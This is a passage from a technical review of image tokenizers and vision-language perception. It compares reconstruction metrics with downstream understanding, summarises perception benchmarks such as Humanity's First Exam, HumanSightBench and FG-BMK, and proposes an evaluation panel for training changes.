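TokBench, a set of reconstruction tests, checks more directly whether text is still readable by running text-recognition software on rebuilt images. It also measures how well faces are preserved. The system in *InsightTok* (2026) scored 28.89 percentage points higher on text than its closest competitor at the same compression. *RoAR-VAE* (2026) reports results for small text separately, because measures of the whole image give little weight to a few small letters.

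### Better reconstruction without better understanding

In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a loss of reconstruction quality matters for the tasks that people use these models for. They used models that both interpret and generate images. Each image tokenizer turned a 256-by-256-pixel image into 256 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They added this vocabulary to a Qwen3 language model, trained the model on up to 60 million samples of text and captioned images, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

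In two of their comparisons, they changed just one part of a tokenizer's training. In GigaTok, they replaced the standard discriminator, a network that pushes reconstructions to look realistic, with one based on DINO. In UniTok, they added a semantic objective that matches images to captions. The table shows results with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters. GenAI-Bench scores how well generated images fit their descriptions, and VQAv2 consists of general questions about photographs.

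| Change | rFID (lower is better) | GenAI-Bench | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-based discriminator in GigaTok | 0.81 → 0.51 | 0.720 → 0.720 | 52.25 → 51.31 |
| Semantic objective in UniTok | 1.86 → 2.23 | 0.670 → 0.690 | 57.21 → 61.28 |

The new discriminator improved reconstruction, but generation stayed the same and understanding got slightly worse. The semantic objective made reconstruction worse but improved generation and understanding. It also raised a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet classes from 15.36% to 59.42%.

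The UniTok result fits the argument that limited bits create a conflict under strong compression. With a vocabulary of 16,384, each token carries at most 14 bits, so an image gets at most 3,584 bits, compared with about 1.6 million for its raw pixels.

Better reconstruction does sometimes help. Li and colleagues also compared three versions of another tokenizer, IBQ, with different vocabulary sizes. The version with the largest vocabulary had the best rFID and did best on the generation and understanding tests.

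One reading of the UniTok result is that fidelity scores exaggerate how much the lost detail matters. *FeaTok* (2026) argues that PSNR does this because it also penalises small shifts of texture that people barely notice. Its PSNR fell from 20.61 to 17.45 dB when its tokens were trained to reproduce DINOv3's features instead of pixels. rFID can also mislead about generation. According to *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026), rFID tests a decoder only on tokens that the encoder made from images, while a generator has to produce good tokens of its own.

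Alternatively, the downstream tests may rarely require the lost detail. Li and colleagues found that the semantic objective mainly made object names in captions easier to predict, and helped far less with colour words. A model can often answer the general questions in VQAv2 if it knows which objects are present. The training settings that worked best for VQAv2 were not the best for TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. The researchers caution that they ran no dedicated test of fine spatial reasoning.

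Both readings can be partly right. A useful next step would be to ask both UniTok models about the colour of a shutter or the small print on a label. If the model trained with the semantic objective did as well as the other, its worse rFID would matter little for understanding. If it did worse, the objective would have caused a loss of detail that VQAv2 scores didn't show.

These experiments used one run per configuration. When Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of one GigaTok model with the data in a different order, its VQAv2 score changed by only 0.04 points, so chance is unlikely to explain UniTok's gain of 4.07. But the GigaTok model's score on part of MME changed by about 40 points, or 5%, which casts some doubt on UniSpace's small average gains, since those came mostly from MME.

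### Easy questions that strong models miss

Newer benchmarks test perception directly with questions that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They also required at least three of four people to answer each question correctly. They then added three variants of each question, for example with different names or a different layout. After further checks, they had 136 families of four questions. Of these 544 questions, 316 include an image.

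They ran 18 models on every question six times. The five most consistent models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score measures how often a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each. If the model answers question $j$ correctly in $c_j$ of its six runs, the family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

One wrong answer among the 24 therefore lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

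If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Extra tries hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right 97.8% of the time with one try and 97.9% with four.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the share of visual errors at 72%. The share depends partly on the mix of questions, 58% of which include an image.

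Longer reasoning helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The small visual gain could mean that some visual information never reached the language model, since reasoning can't replace missing information, or that the information was there and the model kept misreading it.

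Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked the questions in *HumanSightBench* more strictly. Each of the 2,876 questions had to be clear, have a single answer, depend only on what the image shows, and be impossible to answer from the text alone. All three people who tried it also had to answer it correctly. The researchers then removed questions that were already easy for models.

Of the eight models tested, GPT-6-Astra did best, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. These figures are much lower than those in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the questions differ, and neither set is a random sample of what people ask.

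The overall score hides large differences on individual skills. Qwen-3.8-Max was 1.7 points behind GPT-6-Astra overall but ahead on colour (69.2% against 65.4%) and on reading text (62.7% against 58.0%). Fewer than 5% of the questions test counting, so if GPT-6-Astra lost all ability to count, its overall score would fall by only about 1.3 points.

Some errors look like abstraction overriding detail. In one picture, a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto", and all four models the researchers examined read "grito", Spanish for "shout", which fits the shape of the bubble. Another error seems to be nearly the opposite problem. A panda is hidden in a pattern of zigzag stripes, and the models answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox". The researchers attribute this to attending to ears and stripes without putting the whole outline together.

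These benchmarks reveal weak perception, but they don't show that training for abstraction caused it. They test finished models that differ in their encoders, data, size and training, and none of the comparisons varies how strongly training favoured abstract features. Su and colleagues add that a wrong answer can also come from misunderstanding the task, faulty reasoning, or an error by the model that grades the answers. People could zoom in on the original images, while some models received resized ones.

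### Where fine distinctions fail

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to identifying a cause because it tests models' features as well as their answers. Its benchmark, FG-BMK, has about a million questions on subjects such as birds, dogs and aircraft. InternVL3 could tell a bird from an insect in 99.76% of multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell to 90.75% when the options were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and to 61.18% when they were species of the same genus.

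They compared multiple-choice answers with linear probes on the visual features. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL, in percent.

| Images | Multiple-choice answers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.84 | 62.07 |
| Dogs | 96.74 | 79.07 |
| Skin conditions | 60.81 | 70.89 |
| Remote sensing | 70.11 | 93.20 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the visual features limit performance on common subjects such as aircraft, while in specialised fields such as remote sensing the model has trouble connecting good features to the right concepts. The conclusion about remote sensing is convincing because the probe did much better than the model, even though the probe had to choose among all the categories and the model only among a few options. The conclusion about aircraft is weaker, because the probe's harder task could explain its lower score.

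They also examined the step that converts visual features into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model, this step lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 3.39 points on average across five datasets. They suspected that the training captions were too coarse, for example labelling a dog of a particular breed only as a dog. When they retrained the step with text that named the exact category, the average loss shrank by a little under half, so coarse captions seem to cause part of the loss. But breeds and species are abstract features, so this experiment doesn't measure what happened to colour or texture.

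The encoder's training objective also made a large difference. Contrastive training, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart, produced encoders that separated fine categories better than those trained mainly to reconstruct hidden content or generate text. The base-size DINOv2 beat BEiT3-L, a larger encoder trained by reconstruction, by 8.08 points on birds and 9.49 on dogs. Reconstruction may preserve more of a bird's texture without arranging the features so that a linear probe can identify the species.

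Model size mattered much less. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points from the base to the large DINOv2, and by another 0.3 from the large to the giant version. EVA-CLIP, trained on more than 2 billion samples from the web, did not beat DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images. Because Yu and colleagues compared existing models, differences in data and architecture could account for some of the gaps they attribute to the training objective.

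### A test panel for one change in training

A better evaluation would test whether a single change, such as adding UniTok's semantic objective, makes anything worse. Researchers would train versions with and without it, using the same data, architecture, number of tokens and token width. The semantic objective needs extra computation for its text encoder, so researchers should also do a longer run without it that uses the same total compute. Each version needs at least three training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

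The panel would keep abstract, appearance and spatial features separate and test each with a weak and a strong readout.

| Features | Tests | Weak readout | Strong readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Object class, bird species | Linear probe on the average token | Nonlinear probe on all patch tokens |
| Appearance | Colour and texture of each patch, small lettering | Linear probe on each patch token | Nonlinear probe on all patch tokens |
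| Spatial | Matching a crop to its photograph, left or right of an object | Similarity between tokens, or a probe on the average token | Probe that learns how to weight the patches |

The researchers would run these tests at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the encoder's depth and at its output, with an untrained network as a control. To test whether a whole system uses the detail, they would attach the same language model to each version of the encoder and, as Kelly and colleagues did, ask several times and in several wordings about pairs of images that differ in one detail.

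Evaluations should score each of the three kinds of robustness separately and report the actual accuracy alongside the fraction of clean accuracy. They should also test fine categories. When Yu and colleagues attacked EVA-CLIP's input images, its accuracy fell from 93.05% to 50.76% on a general set of objects, but from 88.95% to 24.94% on bird species.

Three kinds of features, two readouts and four depths already give 24 scores, so almost no version will dominate another. If two versions were equally likely to do better on each score, independently of the others, one version would win on all 24 only about once in 8 million comparisons. The researchers should therefore publish every score but choose a few in advance for the Pareto comparison, such as the strong-readout score for each kind of feature at the output and the three robustness scores. They should count differences smaller than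 the variation between runs as ties.

Finally, they would vary the weight of the semantic objective and report the whole Pareto frontier. The invented scores below, which leave out robustness, show why an average isn't enough.

| Weight of the semantic objective | Abstract | Appearance | Spatial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Medium | 75 | 78 | 71 | 74.7 |
| High | 80 | 62 | 73 | 71.7 |

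All three versions are on the frontier. A high weight gives a better average than no weight, even though it lowers the appearance score by 18 points. That loss might be acceptable in a system that sorts photographs by subject, but it would be a problem in one that edits them.
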